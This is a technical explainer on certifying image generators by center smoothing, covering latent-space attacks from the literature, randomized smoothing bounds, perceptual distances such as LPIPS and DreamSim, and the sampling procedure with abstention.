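# Certifying perceptual distances between generated images by smoothing in deep feature space

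## What does it mean to certify an image generator?

An image generator is a neural network that turns a list of numbers, the latent vector, into a picture. A small change to the latent vector can change the picture a great deal, and a deliberately chosen change can have a larger effect than a random one. Certifying a generator means proving an upper bound on how much the picture can change under any change to the latent vector smaller than a stated size. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) gives a way to compute such a bound for pictures, building on earlier proofs about classifiers, the networks that assign labels to images.

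### Generators and latent vectors

Many of the generators in this literature are generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. After training, the generator is a fixed function G that maps a latent vector z to an image G(z), so the same z always gives the same image. A user draws each entry of z at random, usually from a normal distribution. The version of BigGAN that Kumar and Goldstein used takes 128 numbers and returns a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, which is 49,152 numbers.

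In a well-trained GAN, neighbouring latent vectors give similar images, and moving in one direction often has a recognisable effect, such as turning a head. Diffusion models produce a picture by removing noise from a random start in several steps, and this starting noise serves as the latent vector. In *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, Schaerf (2025) found that the space of starting noise is only partly smooth, with related pictures inside a small neighbourhood but a quick jump to something else beyond it.

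Even in GANs, smoothness varies greatly by direction. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, measured how fast the image changes as the latent vector moves in different directions, using LPIPS, a distance between images computed from the features of a deep network. In the GANs they tested, which included BigGAN and StyleGAN2, the rates spanned five to ten orders of magnitude, and a handful of directions accounted for most of the change. A random direction mixes all of these directions and its rate is an average, so random directions all have similar rates. Wang and Ponce describe this as an illusion of isotropy. Somebody who tests a generator with small random changes to the latent vector will therefore get consistent results but will almost never try the direction in which the image changes fastest.

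### Attacks through the latent vector

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, were among the first to attack generative models. They attacked variational autoencoders (VAEs) and a hybrid of VAE and GAN. A VAE has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a latent vector, and a decoder, a generator that rebuilds the picture from that vector. Kos and colleagues imagine two people who save bandwidth by sending each other only latent vectors. An attacker gives the sender a picture of a kitten with slight, carefully computed changes. The sender sees a kitten and sends its latent vector, but the receiver's decoder produces a different picture chosen by the attacker, such as a request for money.

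The attack worked well on simple data. The decoder reconstructed almost all of 100 altered images of handwritten digits other than zero as zeros, while random noise of the same magnitude did not significantly change the reconstructions. For photographs of street numbers, the decoder produced convincing zeros from about 85 of 100 altered images.

Kumar and Goldstein motivate their work with a somewhat different attack, in which the adversary changes the latent vector itself by a small Euclidean distance. The experiments of Kos and colleagues don't quite establish that such an attack is possible. Their attack makes a small change to the picture, which causes the encoder to move the latent vector to the target's, and that may be far away. So the result is mainly evidence that encoders are fragile.

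Two later papers attack the latent vector directly. *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models* (Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi, 2019) used gradient descent to find latent vectors that make a GAN reproduce an arbitrary target, and got a generator trained on celebrity faces to produce pictures of unrelated things. Nearly all the vectors found for a set of smaller GANs passed statistical tests for being ordinary random draws. But the search was unrestricted, and the vectors it found were not close to any particular starting vector. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) did start from given vectors, adding an optimised change, with no cap on its size, to random inputs of the face generator StyleGANv2. The resulting faces had heavy artifacts.

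The closest match to the threat that Kumar and Goldstein describe comes from work that was not about attacks. In *JIVE*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) wanted text-to-image models to give more varied pictures for the same prompt. In FLUX.1-schnell, a recent diffusion-style model, the starting latent has 65,536 entries and a typical length of about 256. Zhang and colleagues added a single step of length 12, under 5% of that length, along directions they estimated would change the final image most. Over 1,632 prompts with 16 images each, the mean pixel distance between images for the same prompt rose from about 310 to about 442. For the prompt "A scientist", the unmodified model gave similar compositions, while the modified runs, from the same starting latents, gave distinct people and backgrounds. The images matched their prompts about as well as before, but their quality fell somewhat.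 A chosen step of limited size therefore gave a clearly different picture, and chosen directions consistently did better than random ones.

### Proof and track record

If an engineer modifies a generator to resist such changes and no known attack succeeds against it, the modification is an empirical defence. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that testing a classifier's empirical defence shows at most that a specific attack failed to find a harmful change. Researchers later broke many such defences with stronger attacks. Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, expected that the existing defences for VAEs might be broken too.

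Training an image generator for smoothness does not certify it either. *Smooth Diffusion* (2023) adds a training penalty that pushes a diffusion model towards a constant ratio between the change in the latent and the change in the image. The penalty helps with editing and interpolation and may well make the model better behaved on average, but it gives no bound on how much the image can change when the latent changes in a way nobody has tested.

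A certificate specifies a set of allowed changes, here those that move the latent vector by a Euclidean distance of at most ε1, and comes with a proof that covers all of them. The proof holds however an attacker finds the change, even by a method that does not exist yet. It does not cover changes outside the set. Most certification methods that scale to large networks are conservative, meaning that they sometimes fail to certify a safe input. For a generator, the certified bound may therefore be larger than any image change an attacker could cause, so a large bound is not evidence that a successful attack exists.

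### What has to stay the same

Certifying a classifier means proving that the label stays the same everywhere in the set. An image generator produces no such label, and Barrett and colleagues observe that because a VAE's outputs are continuous, any change to the input will almost surely change the output at least slightly. If every pixel had to stay the same, only generators that ignore their input would pass.

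The requirement therefore has to be that the output moves *little*, and this calls for a way to measure how far it moves. Barrett and colleagues used the Euclidean distance between pixel values. Since a VAE also draws random numbers while it runs, they asked that the outputs for the original and the changed input lie within a distance r of each other with more than a chosen probability. (An earlier paper, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020), asks only that a reconstruction fall within radius r more often than not.)

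Kumar and Goldstein leave the distance open. Write f for the original network, the base model, and f̄ for the smoothed model that they build from it. Let d be a distance between outputs. For a given input x and a given input radius ε1, they compute a number ε2, the certified output radius, such that with high probability

for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ ε1:  d(f̄(x), f̄(x′)) ≤ ε2.

Here ‖x − x′‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change. The user picks ε1, and the procedure returns an ε2 specific to the latent vector x. The classifier's guarantee is the special case where d is 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones, so any ε2 below 1 means the label stays the same.

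The usefulness of the statement depends on the distance d. Kumar and Goldstein also certified a face detector, which outputs a box, using one minus the overlap of two boxes as the distance. An ε2 of 0.2 then means that the boxes overlap by at least 80%, which is easy to picture. For BigGAN's images they used LPIPS, whose values have no such direct interpretation.

### Randomized smoothing and the Gaussian bound

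The proof goes back to randomized smoothing, a method for classifiers. Given any classifier f and a noise level σ, the method makes many copies of an input x, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy, and runs f on all of them. The smoothed classifier returns the label that f gives most often. Other researchers had already proved guarantees for this method, and Cohen and colleagues found the best possible one for Gaussian noise.

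Their argument rests on a fact about probabilities. Suppose that some event happens with probability p on noisy copies of x. Then on noisy copies of any point x′ within distance ε of x, it happens with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(t) is the probability that a normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most t. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. The inverse Φ⁻¹ maps a probability back to the threshold t.

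For example, if p is 0.9 and ε is σ/2, then Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − 0.5) ≈ Φ(1.28 − 0.5) ≈ 0.78. An event that happens on 90% of the noisy copies of x must therefore happen on at least 78% of the noisy copies of every point within σ/2 of x. This lower bound falls to about 61% at a distance of σ and to 50% at 1.28σ. For a classifier with two labels, 1.28σ is the certified radius, because the winning label keeps its majority up to that distance.

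To see where the formula comes from, imagine an adversary who may design the event itself. It must have probability p around x, and the adversary wants its probability around x′ to be as low as possible. The noise forms a cloud around each of the two points, and the clouds have the same shape and differ only in their centre. For any location, compare the density of the cloud around x′ with the density of the cloud around x. This ratio grows steadily in the direction from x to x′. The adversary should therefore fill the quota p with the locations where the ratio is lowest, which are the ones farthest back, away from x′. The result is a half-space: everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the line from x to x′. (Cohen and colleagues justify this step with an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests.)

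With a half-space, only the position along that line matters. The boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations ahead of x. Moving the centre of the cloud from x to x′ reduces this distance by ε/σ standard deviations, which is the subtraction in the formula. No other event with probability p under the cloud at x has a lower probability under the cloud at x′. A linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the change attains this minimum, so nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about f than the probability p.

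The result does not depend on the number of dimensions. In 128 dimensions, a noise vector is typically about 11σ long, while the change in the example is only σ/2 long. One interpretation, from Cohen and colleagues, is that the large random changes drown out the small deliberate one.

The noise reduces accuracy because the network must work on corrupted inputs. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 was right on 67% of the test images, and provably right against every change of length up to 0.5 on 49%. For changes of length up to 2, the best noise level was σ = 0.5, and the two figures fell to 57% and 19%. We can't compute p exactly for a neural network, so we estimate it from samples with a margin for error. The certificate therefore holds with a high probability that the user sets in advance.

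Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about f, and the argument above does not depend on the event being about a label. As Kumar and Goldstein note, the bound holds for any function of the input that takes only the values 0 and 1, so it applies to any yes/no question. For example, we can fix a reference image and a radius R and ask whether the generator's picture lies within distance R of the reference. If the answer is yes for 90% of the noisy copies of a latent vector, it is yes for at least 78% of the noisy copies of every latent vector within σ/2 of it. The generator can be arbitrarily jagged, and at this step the distance need not satisfy any conditions.

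This describes shares of a cloud of pictures, but we need a statement about the distance between two single outputs. Center smoothing therefore returns one picture for each cloud, the center of a small ball that contains at least half of the cloud's pictures.

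## How is the likeness of two images measured with deep-network features?

Defining a ball of images requires a distance between images. The simplest is the Euclidean distance between pixel values, which compares each pixel only with the pixel at the same position in the other image. Shifting black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, so the pixel distance is the largest possible. Yet *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir et al., 2023) gives a one-pixel shift as an example of a change that looks identical to a human observer. Replacing the stripes with an even grey removes the pattern, but each pixel changes by only half as much, so the pixel distance is half as large. Similarly, people see a large change when an ordinary photograph is blurred, but the pixel distance is small.

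Perceptual distances compare features, which are numbers that a deep network computes from an image while solving another task, such as naming the object in it. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), the distance that Kumar and Goldstein used for BigGAN, comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* by Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018). Despite the name, a higher value means that the images are less alike. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) note in *LipSim* that LPIPS does not fully solve the problem with one-pixel shifts.

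### Computing LPIPS

A convolutional network such as VGG, which learned to classify the photographs of ImageNet, processes an image in layers. The output of layer l is a grid of H_l by W_l positions with a list of numbers at each position, one number per channel. Each channel measures how strongly some pattern is present around that position. The computation then goes as follows:

1. Run both images through the same network and keep the outputs of several layers (five for VGG).
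2. At every position, divide the list of numbers by its Euclidean length, so that it becomes a vector of length 1.
3. Subtract the second image's vectors from the first's, position by position. Multiply each channel's difference by a fixed weight for that channel, and square the result.
4. Add the squares over the channels and average over the positions.
5. Add up the results for all layers.

As a formula,

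d(I₁, I₂) = Σ_l 1/(H_l W_l) Σ_p ‖ s_l ⊙ (y_l,p(I₁) − y_l,p(I₂)) ‖₂².

Here p runs over the positions in layer l, y_l,p(I) is the normalised vector of image I at that position, s_l is the list of channel weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

In an example with one position and two channels, both with weight 1, the first image has features (3, 4) and the second has (4, 3). Normalising gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The differences are −0.2 and 0.2, and the distance is the sum of their squares, 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the second image had features (6, 8), normalising would give (0.6, 0.8) again and the distance would be 0, because normalising discards the overall strength of the features at a position and keeps only their proportions.

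For proofs, it is easier to string all the normalised features of an image together into one long vector φ(I). Kumar and Goldstein write the distance as

d(I₁, I₂) = Σ_i w_i (φ_i(I₁) − φ_i(I₂))².

Each w_i absorbs the square of the channel weight and the division by the number of positions.

### Fitting the weights to human choices

Zhang and colleagues fitted the channel weights to their own data set, BAPPS. They took patches of 64 by 64 pixels from photographs and distorted each one in two ways, for example with noise, blur, compression or artifacts typical of neural networks. They then asked online workers which version was closer to the original, a task psychologists call a two-alternative forced choice. The workers took about three seconds per answer. Zhang and colleagues kept the patches small so that people would judge low-level likeness more than the content of the scene.

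VGG stays fixed, and the distance has only 1,472 fitted weights, one per channel. A small auxiliary network takes the distances from the original to each of its two distorted versions and outputs the probability that a person picks a given version. Training adjusts the weights and the auxiliary network to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. Where the two workers who judged a training example disagreed, the target is 0.5. After every step, the procedure sets any negative weight to zero, because a larger difference in a feature should never reduce the distance between two patches. The proof below also requires nonnegative weights. In the version of LPIPS based on AlexNet, an older and smaller network, about half of the weights ended up exactly zero, including about 80% of those in the first layer.

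Zhang and colleagues also tried retraining the whole network on the human choices. This improved the scores on distortions like those in the training data but slightly lowered them on the output of real image-processing algorithms.

### How well LPIPS agrees with people

Each test example in BAPPS has five votes, and a distance's score is the share of votes that agree with its ranking. If four out of five people chose the first version, a distance that ranks the first version as closer scores 0.8. People score lower on average, because two people drawn at random from a group split 80/20 agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

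In 2018, the VGG version of LPIPS scored 69.2%, compared with 63.2% for pixel distance, 73.9% for people and 50% for guessing. LPIPS closed a bit more than half of the gap between pixel distance and people. Most of this gain came from the features rather than the fitting, since VGG with equal weights scored 67.0%. The features have to come from a trained network, because one with random parameters scored only 64.3%. The advantage over pixel distance is smaller on the outputs of real algorithms for tasks such as deblurring and colourisation, which were not used in the fitting. On these, LPIPS scored 64.1%, pixel distance 60.3% and people 69.5%.

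Hepburn, Santos-Rodriguez and Portilla (2024), in *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions to Two-Alternative Forced Choice*, object that reducing each comparison to right or wrong treats a unanimous vote and a near tie alike. Partial credit for split votes softens this problem. Forced choices also test only the *order* of two distances, which is a more serious problem for certification. Replacing LPIPS with its square root, for example, would change neither the outcome of any comparison nor the score. The scores are decent evidence that LPIPS ranks changes roughly as people do, but we can't learn from them how different two images look at an LPIPS of, say, 0.3.

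Zhang and colleagues ran a second test, in which people saw two patches for a second each and said whether they were the same. Methods that did well on one test tended to do well on the other (correlation 0.93). But this test, too, scored only how well a distance ranks pairs from most to least confusable.

### DreamSim

A move in a generator's latent space can change an animal's pose or a scene's layout, and patches of 64 by 64 pixels hardly capture these changes. Fu and colleagues developed DreamSim to measure such differences. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 100,000 sets of three images, each set from a single prompt, and asked people which of two images in a set was more similar to the third. The resulting data set, NIGHTS, contains the 20,019 sets that received at least six votes, all in agreement.

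DreamSim takes its features from three vision transformers called DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP. Each of them returns one vector for the whole image, and DreamSim joins the three vectors into a single one, f(I). The distance is the cosine distance

d(I₁, I₂) = 1 − cos(f(I₁), f(I₂)),

where cos is the inner product of the two vectors after scaling both to length 1. Fu and colleagues then adjusted under 1% of the networks' parameters to fit the human choices. The training penalty vanishes once the image that people chose is closer than the other one by at least 0.05. On test images from NIGHTS, agreement with people rose from 90.8% to 96.2%. Such numbers are not comparable with those on BAPPS, where people often disagree with each other. With unanimous votes, a perfect score is possible.

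In another test, replacing the foreground of the images with random noise changed DreamSim's choices more than replacing the background did. A bound on the DreamSim distance therefore probably constrains the main object more tightly than its surroundings.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (Zhao, Lin and Zhu, 2026) and *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) each tested both distances on both data sets. The table gives the percentage agreement with people. PSNR is a standard measure that ranks images by pixel distance, and TPIPS is a new distance from the second paper.

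| Distance | BAPPS, Zhao and colleagues | BAPPS, Wang and colleagues | NIGHTS, Zhao and colleagues | NIGHTS, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 63.3 | – | 56.9 | – |
| LPIPS | 66.2 | 68.4 | 74.5 | 76.4 |
| DreamSim | 68.3 | 68.3 | 95.7 | 96.2 |
| TPIPS | – | 67.3 | – | 94.0 |

The two papers differ by about two points on LPIPS, so gaps of that size mean little. Scores on BAPPS have hardly changed since 2018. *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)* (2025) gives 62.9% for PSNR, close to the old figure for pixel distance. Zhao and colleagues calculated that two people agree 73.1% of the time, and none of the distances they tested reached that figure. On NIGHTS, DreamSim scores much higher than LPIPS. Its training on NIGHTS gives it an advantage, but TPIPS came close without that training.

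Wang and colleagues argue that no single number can capture likeness, because likeness depends on what one compares. They showed people three images and asked which was the odd one out in a stated respect, such as pose or lighting. Two people chose the same image 67.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. LPIPS matched people's choices 46.2% of the time, DreamSim 50.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the general-purpose models in the test, 58.4%.

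### What the proof needs from a distance

A mathematical metric is zero only between identical points. It is also symmetric, meaning that d(a, b) = d(b, a), and obeys the triangle inequality, d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c). Kumar and Goldstein's proof uses the last two properties but not the first, so it also applies to pseudometrics, which have those two properties but can be zero between different points. One of their examples is total variation distance, which subtracts one image from the other and adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of the result. If we brighten every pixel of an image by the same amount, its distance from the original is zero. A certificate in terms of a pseudometric is valid, but it doesn't restrict changes that leave the distance at zero.

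LPIPS is symmetric because swapping the images only flips the signs of the differences, which are then squared. Its formula also allows different images to have a distance of zero when their features differ only in overall strength at each position, or only in channels with weight zero.

The triangle inequality matters because center smoothing bounds the distance between two images through a third point close to both. LPIPS violates this inequality because it adds up squared feature differences. Suppose three images have the values 0, 1 and 2 in a single feature with weight 1. The distance from the first to the third is 4, but the distances from the first to the second and from the second to the third are 1 each, which add up to only 2.

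Kumar and Goldstein show that a relaxed triangle inequality is enough,

d(a, c) ≤ γ (d(a, b) + d(b, c)),

at the price of a larger bound. LPIPS satisfies it with γ = 2. To prove this, look at one feature and write u for the difference between a and b and v for the difference between b and c. The difference between a and c is then u + v, and

(u + v)² = 2u² + 2v² − (u − v)² ≤ 2(u² + v²).

Multiplying by w_i and adding over all features gives the claim. The weights must not be negative, because a negative weight would reverse the inequality for its feature. The two sides are equal when u = v in every feature with nonzero weight, which means that b lies halfway between a and c in those features. This is the case in the example, where 4 = 2(1 + 1), so no constant below 2 works for sums of squares in general.

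The vectors in LPIPS have length 1, however, and the point halfway between two different vectors of length 1 is always shorter. If all weights are positive, LPIPS can therefore come arbitrarily close to the factor of 2 but never reach it. It can reach 2 if some weights are zero. For example, the vectors (0, 1), (0.5, 0.87) and (1, 0) all have length 1 up to rounding. If the first channel has weight 1 and the second has weight 0, the two steps are 0.25 each and the distance from the first vector to the last is 1, which is twice their sum.

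### Taking the square root

There is a way to get the ordinary triangle inequality back. Multiply each feature by the square root of its weight and call the result ψ(I), so that ψ_i(I) = √w_i φ_i(I). Then

d(I₁, I₂) = ‖ψ(I₁) − ψ(I₂)‖₂².

The square root of LPIPS is thus a Euclidean distance between weighted features, so it obeys the triangle inequality. In the example with features 0, 1 and 2, the square root is 2 between features 0 and 2, which equals the sum of 1 between features 0 and 1 and 1 between features 1 and 2.

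Some papers use the name LPIPS for the square root of the squared distance. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) writes the unweighted LPIPS distance as a plain Euclidean distance between features and certifies classifiers with it. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also defines the distance on normalised features alone, and notes that the original adds learned weights. Values from different papers may therefore be on different scales. For example, 0.25 in the squared form is 0.5 in the square-root form.

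The square root also gives a tighter bound. If the two steps have LPIPS values p and q, the relaxed inequality bounds the LPIPS value between the first and last images by 2(p + q), while the root bounds it by (√p + √q)². The second bound is smaller unless p = q, when the two are equal. For p = 1 and q = 0.01, the bounds are 2.02 and 1.21.

Ghazanfari and colleagues argue that perceptual distances generally violate the triangle inequality, and that center smoothing's use of an approximate version makes its bound "excessively loose". Kumar and Goldstein's center-smoothing bound for LPIPS does have a factor of ten where the bound for an ordinary metric would have three. But the violation comes from squaring the distance, not from the deep features, so it depends on the scale chosen for the distance.

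### From features to images

The cosine distance behaves in the same way. For two vectors u and v of length 1,

‖u − v‖₂² = 1 + 1 − 2 u·v = 2(1 − cos(u, v)),

so the cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance. The vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) from above have a squared distance of 0.08 and a cosine distance of 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. DreamSim is therefore symmetric, satisfies the relaxed inequality with γ = 2, and obeys the ordinary one after taking the square root. Without the root it can fail clearly. Two vectors at a right angle have a cosine distance of 1, but going through the vector halfway between them takes two steps of only 0.29 each.

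All of this concerns feature vectors, and a certificate for a generator has to be about images. The step from one to the other is short. Let φ be any function that turns an image into features, let D be a distance between features, and define d(I₁, I₂) = D(φ(I₁), φ(I₂)). An inequality that holds for every three feature vectors holds in particular for the features of three images. As Kumar and Goldstein write it out,

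d(I₁, I₂) = D(φ(I₁), φ(I₂)) ≤ γ (D(φ(I₁), φ(I₃)) + D(φ(I₃), φ(I₂))) = γ (d(I₁, I₃) + d(I₃, I₂)).

φ can use any network. The distance between images is also symmetric, but it can be zero for two different images, because φ may give them the same features. Not every feature vector comes from an image. For example, the point halfway between the features of two images may not be the features of any image.

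The argument requires the network to process each image separately, which some of the newest methods don't do. Wang and colleagues gave general-purpose models two images together and had them rate the likeness from 0 to 10. The rating could depend on which image came first, so they averaged over both orders. The average is symmetric, but it isn't guaranteed to satisfy even a relaxed triangle inequality. The version of TPIPS in the table uses a text prompt that names the aspect to compare, computes a separate vector for each image given that prompt, and takes the cosine between the two vectors. For a fixed prompt, one minus this cosine has the properties the proof needs, so a certificate could in principle be about pose or colour alone.

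## How does center smoothing bound the change in a generator's output?

As in randomized smoothing for classifiers, we run the generator f on many copies of a latent vector x, adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each copy. The smoothed model f̄ has to return one picture to represent all the results, and this picture should change little when we replace x with a nearby latent vector x′. To keep the argument simple, we assume that the distance d between pictures is symmetric and obeys the ordinary triangle inequality, as the square root of LPIPS does.

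### One picture for the whole cloud

Averaging the pictures pixel by pixel may not give a representative picture. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with averaging the outputs of models that predict quantities such as a car's path. A single extreme output can pull the average out of any desired range, and when the outputs fall into separate groups, the average may resemble none of them. For example, if a car at a junction will either turn left at once or wait first, the average of the two paths matches neither. Similarly, averaging a picture of a dog facing left with one of a dog facing right superimposes the two dogs.

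Kumar and Goldstein use the center of a ball instead. Let the ball B(z, r) be the set of all pictures within distance r of a picture z, and write X for a noisy copy of x. The smoothed output f̄(x) is the picture z that allows the smallest radius r with

P[f(X) ∈ B(z, r)] ≥ 1/2.

We find the smallest ball that contains at least half of the cloud and return its center. We write r\*(x) for the ball's radius. If several balls tie for smallest, we can return any of their centers.

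An example with ten numbers instead of pictures shows how the center treats outliers. The numbers are 1, 1.8, 1.9, 2, 2.1, 2.2, 3, 4, 50 and 90, and a ball is an interval. The shortest interval that holds five of the numbers runs from 1.8 to 2.2, so the center is 2 and the radius is 0.2. The average is 15.8. If the largest number grows from 90 to 900, the average rises to 96.8, while the center stays at 2.

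Statisticians describe this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the share of the data that somebody has to corrupt in order to move the result arbitrarily far. For an average, one corrupted value is enough. *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* (2025) gives a proof that the breakdown point is at least one half, in any metric space, for a close relative of our center, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. The center of the smallest ball is just as resistant. If more than half of the outputs lie within a distance s of some picture c, the center lies within 2s of c, wherever the other outputs are. (This follows from the overlap argument below.)

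The center can still jump. Suppose that 52% of the cloud looks almost exactly like picture A and 48% almost exactly like a very different picture B. Then f̄(x) is close to A, but a small change to the latent vector may reverse the shares and move the output close to B. Center smoothing gives a bound large enough to cover this jump but doesn't prevent it.

Figueiredo and colleagues still average the outputs, but they first sort them into clusters and drop the most extreme values in each. They then return one of the cluster averages at random, with larger clusters more likely to be chosen. This suits a driving model, where an unlikely path may be the dangerous one and should not be ignored. Center smoothing ignores a minority group of outputs if the majority is compact, but it requires only distances between outputs, so it also works for outputs that cannot be averaged sensibly.

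### Why two balls must overlap

To bound the distance between f̄(x) and f̄(x′), we first need a ball around f̄(x) that is large enough to hold most of the cloud around x′ as well. Let R be a radius such that, for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ ε1,

P[f(X′) ∈ B(f̄(x), R)] > 1/2,

where X′ is a noisy copy of x′. Kumar and Goldstein's first theorem is that for all these x′,

d(f̄(x), f̄(x′)) ≤ 2R.

The proof compares two balls and counts how much of the cloud around x′ each of them holds. The ball of radius R around f̄(x) holds more than half of it, by the choice of R. The ball of radius r\*(x′) around f̄(x′) holds at least half of it, by the definition of the smoothed output. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so the balls can't be disjoint. Some picture y lies in both. It is at most R away from f̄(x) and at most r\*(x′) away from f̄(x′), so by the triangle inequality

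d(f̄(x), f̄(x′)) ≤ R + r\*(x′).

The last step is to show that r\*(x′) is at most R. By definition, r\*(x′) is the radius of the smallest ball, with any center, that holds at least half of the cloud around x′. The ball of radius R around f̄(x) also holds at least half of this cloud, so the smallest such ball has radius at most R. (The published proof refers to the cloud around x here, but the argument requires the cloud around x′.) The sum is therefore at most 2R.

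The proof uses the triangle inequality once, and it uses symmetry to equate the distance from y to f̄(x′) with the distance from f̄(x′) to y. It doesn't depend on the outputs being images, on the number of pixels or on how the generator works. If the distance satisfies only the relaxed triangle inequality with constant γ, the bound is multiplied by γ and becomes 2γR.

The condition on R must be a strict inequality. If each ball held exactly half of the cloud, one ball could contain all the pictures like A and the other all the pictures like B, so the centers could be any distance apart.

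The factor of two is also necessary in general. Let the outputs be numbers again, with f̄(x) = 0 and R = 1. Suppose 45% of the outputs around x′ are −1, 10% are 1 and 45% are 2.9. The interval from −1 to 1 contains 55% of them, as the condition requires. But the interval from 1 to 2.9 also contains 55% and is slightly shorter, so f̄(x′) is its midpoint, 1.95, which is almost 2R away from f̄(x).

The Gaussian bound lets us find a suitable R from the cloud around x alone, so we don't have to run the generator around each of the infinitely many possible x′. It implies that a ball holding a share Φ(ε1/σ) of the cloud around x also holds at least half of the cloud around any x′ within ε1 of x. If ε1 = σ, this share is about 84%, so we can take R to be a radius at which the ball around f̄(x) holds just over 84% of the cloud around x.

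### Finding a center from samples

The theorem assumes that we know f̄(x) and the exact shares of the cloud, but in practice we have only a finite number of outputs. Even for these, finding the smallest ball that holds half of them is NP-complete for a general distance, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Center smoothing takes its name from this problem, the 1-center problem with outliers.

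Kumar and Goldstein settle for a ball that is at most twice as large as the best one:

1. Draw n noisy copies of x and run the generator on each of them.
2. Compute the distance between every two outputs.
3. For each output, take the median of its distances to all the outputs, including itself. A ball of this radius around the output holds at least half of the sample.
4. Choose the output with the smallest median distance.

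To see why the factor is at most two, let r be the radius of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the sampled outputs, with any picture allowed as its center. Any two outputs in this ball are each within r of its center, so by the triangle inequality they are at most 2r apart. A ball of radius 2r around any one of them therefore contains at least half of the sample, which means that output's median distance is at most 2r. The output chosen in step 4 has the smallest median distance of all, so its median distance is also at most 2r.

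For example, suppose that a quarter of the outputs are at −1, a quarter are at 1 and the rest are scattered far away. The smallest ball that covers both groups has its center at 0 and a radius of 1, but none of the outputs is at 0. A ball centered at −1 or 1 needs a radius of 2 to cover both groups. The radius increases less when some outputs are close to the best center, as one would expect when the outputs are densest in the middle, but the certificate still assumes the worst case.

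For the Euclidean distance, better approximations exist that come as close to the best radius as one likes. They might reduce the loss for the square root of LPIPS, which is a Euclidean distance between feature vectors. But the center they find would be a vector in feature space, and there may be no picture with those features. Step 4 always returns a picture that the generator made from a latent vector near x. This picture looks as good as the generator's other outputs in this neighbourhood, and there is no need to turn features back into pixels.

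The rule is older than center smoothing. Hsu and Sabato (2013), in *Loss Minimization and Parameter Estimation with Heavy Tails*, used it to estimate an unknown quantity from data with occasional extreme values and traced the idea to a 1983 textbook by Nemirovsky and Yudin. They split the data into groups, compute an estimate from each, and choose the estimate for which the smallest ball centered on it and containing more than half of the estimates has the least radius. If more than half of the estimates are within ε of the true value, the chosen one is within 3ε. Their proof has the same two parts. Any estimate within ε of the true value has more than half of the estimates within 2ε of it, so the chosen estimate's ball has radius at most 2ε. This ball overlaps the ball of radius ε around the true value, and the two radii add up to 3ε. The final bound in center smoothing has a factor of three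 for the same reason, with the smoothed output for x in place of the true value.

### Checking the center, and abstaining

The ball from step 4 holds half of the sample, but because we picked it to fit that sample, it may hold somewhat less than half of the whole cloud. The proof still works if the other ball holds enough extra to make up the shortfall. Kumar and Goldstein therefore introduce a margin Δ. The ball around the computed center for x′ must hold at least 1/2 − Δ of the cloud around x′, and the ball around the computed center for x must hold more than 1/2 + Δ of the same cloud, so the two shares still add up to more than 1.

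Hoeffding's inequality provides the statistics for this step. Fix a ball, then draw n independent outputs. The probability that the share of the sample in the ball falls short of the true share by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²), and the same limit holds for an excess of more than t. The user chooses an allowed failure probability α1, which sets the sampling error to

Δ1 = √(ln(2/α1) / (2n)).

With n = 10,000 and α1 = 0.005, Δ1 is about 0.017. Kumar and Goldstein use Hoeffding's inequality twice, and each use may fail with probability α1/2.

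One use of Hoeffding's inequality is to bound the size of the ball found from the sample. Consider the smallest ball that holds at least 1/2 + Δ1 of the true cloud. By the inequality, this ball very probably holds at least half of the sample too. If it does, the smallest ball that holds at least half of the sample is no larger. We need this step to compare a radius found from a sample with the radii in the proof, which refer to the true cloud.

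We also use the inequality to bound the true share of outputs that fall into the ball from step 4. We draw n fresh outputs and compute the share ρ that falls into the ball. We can't reuse the old sample because the inequality requires a ball fixed before the draw. The true share is then very probably at least ρ − Δ1. The procedure returns the center if ρ − Δ1 is at least 1/2 − Δ and Δ1 is at most Δ. Otherwise it abstains and returns no picture.

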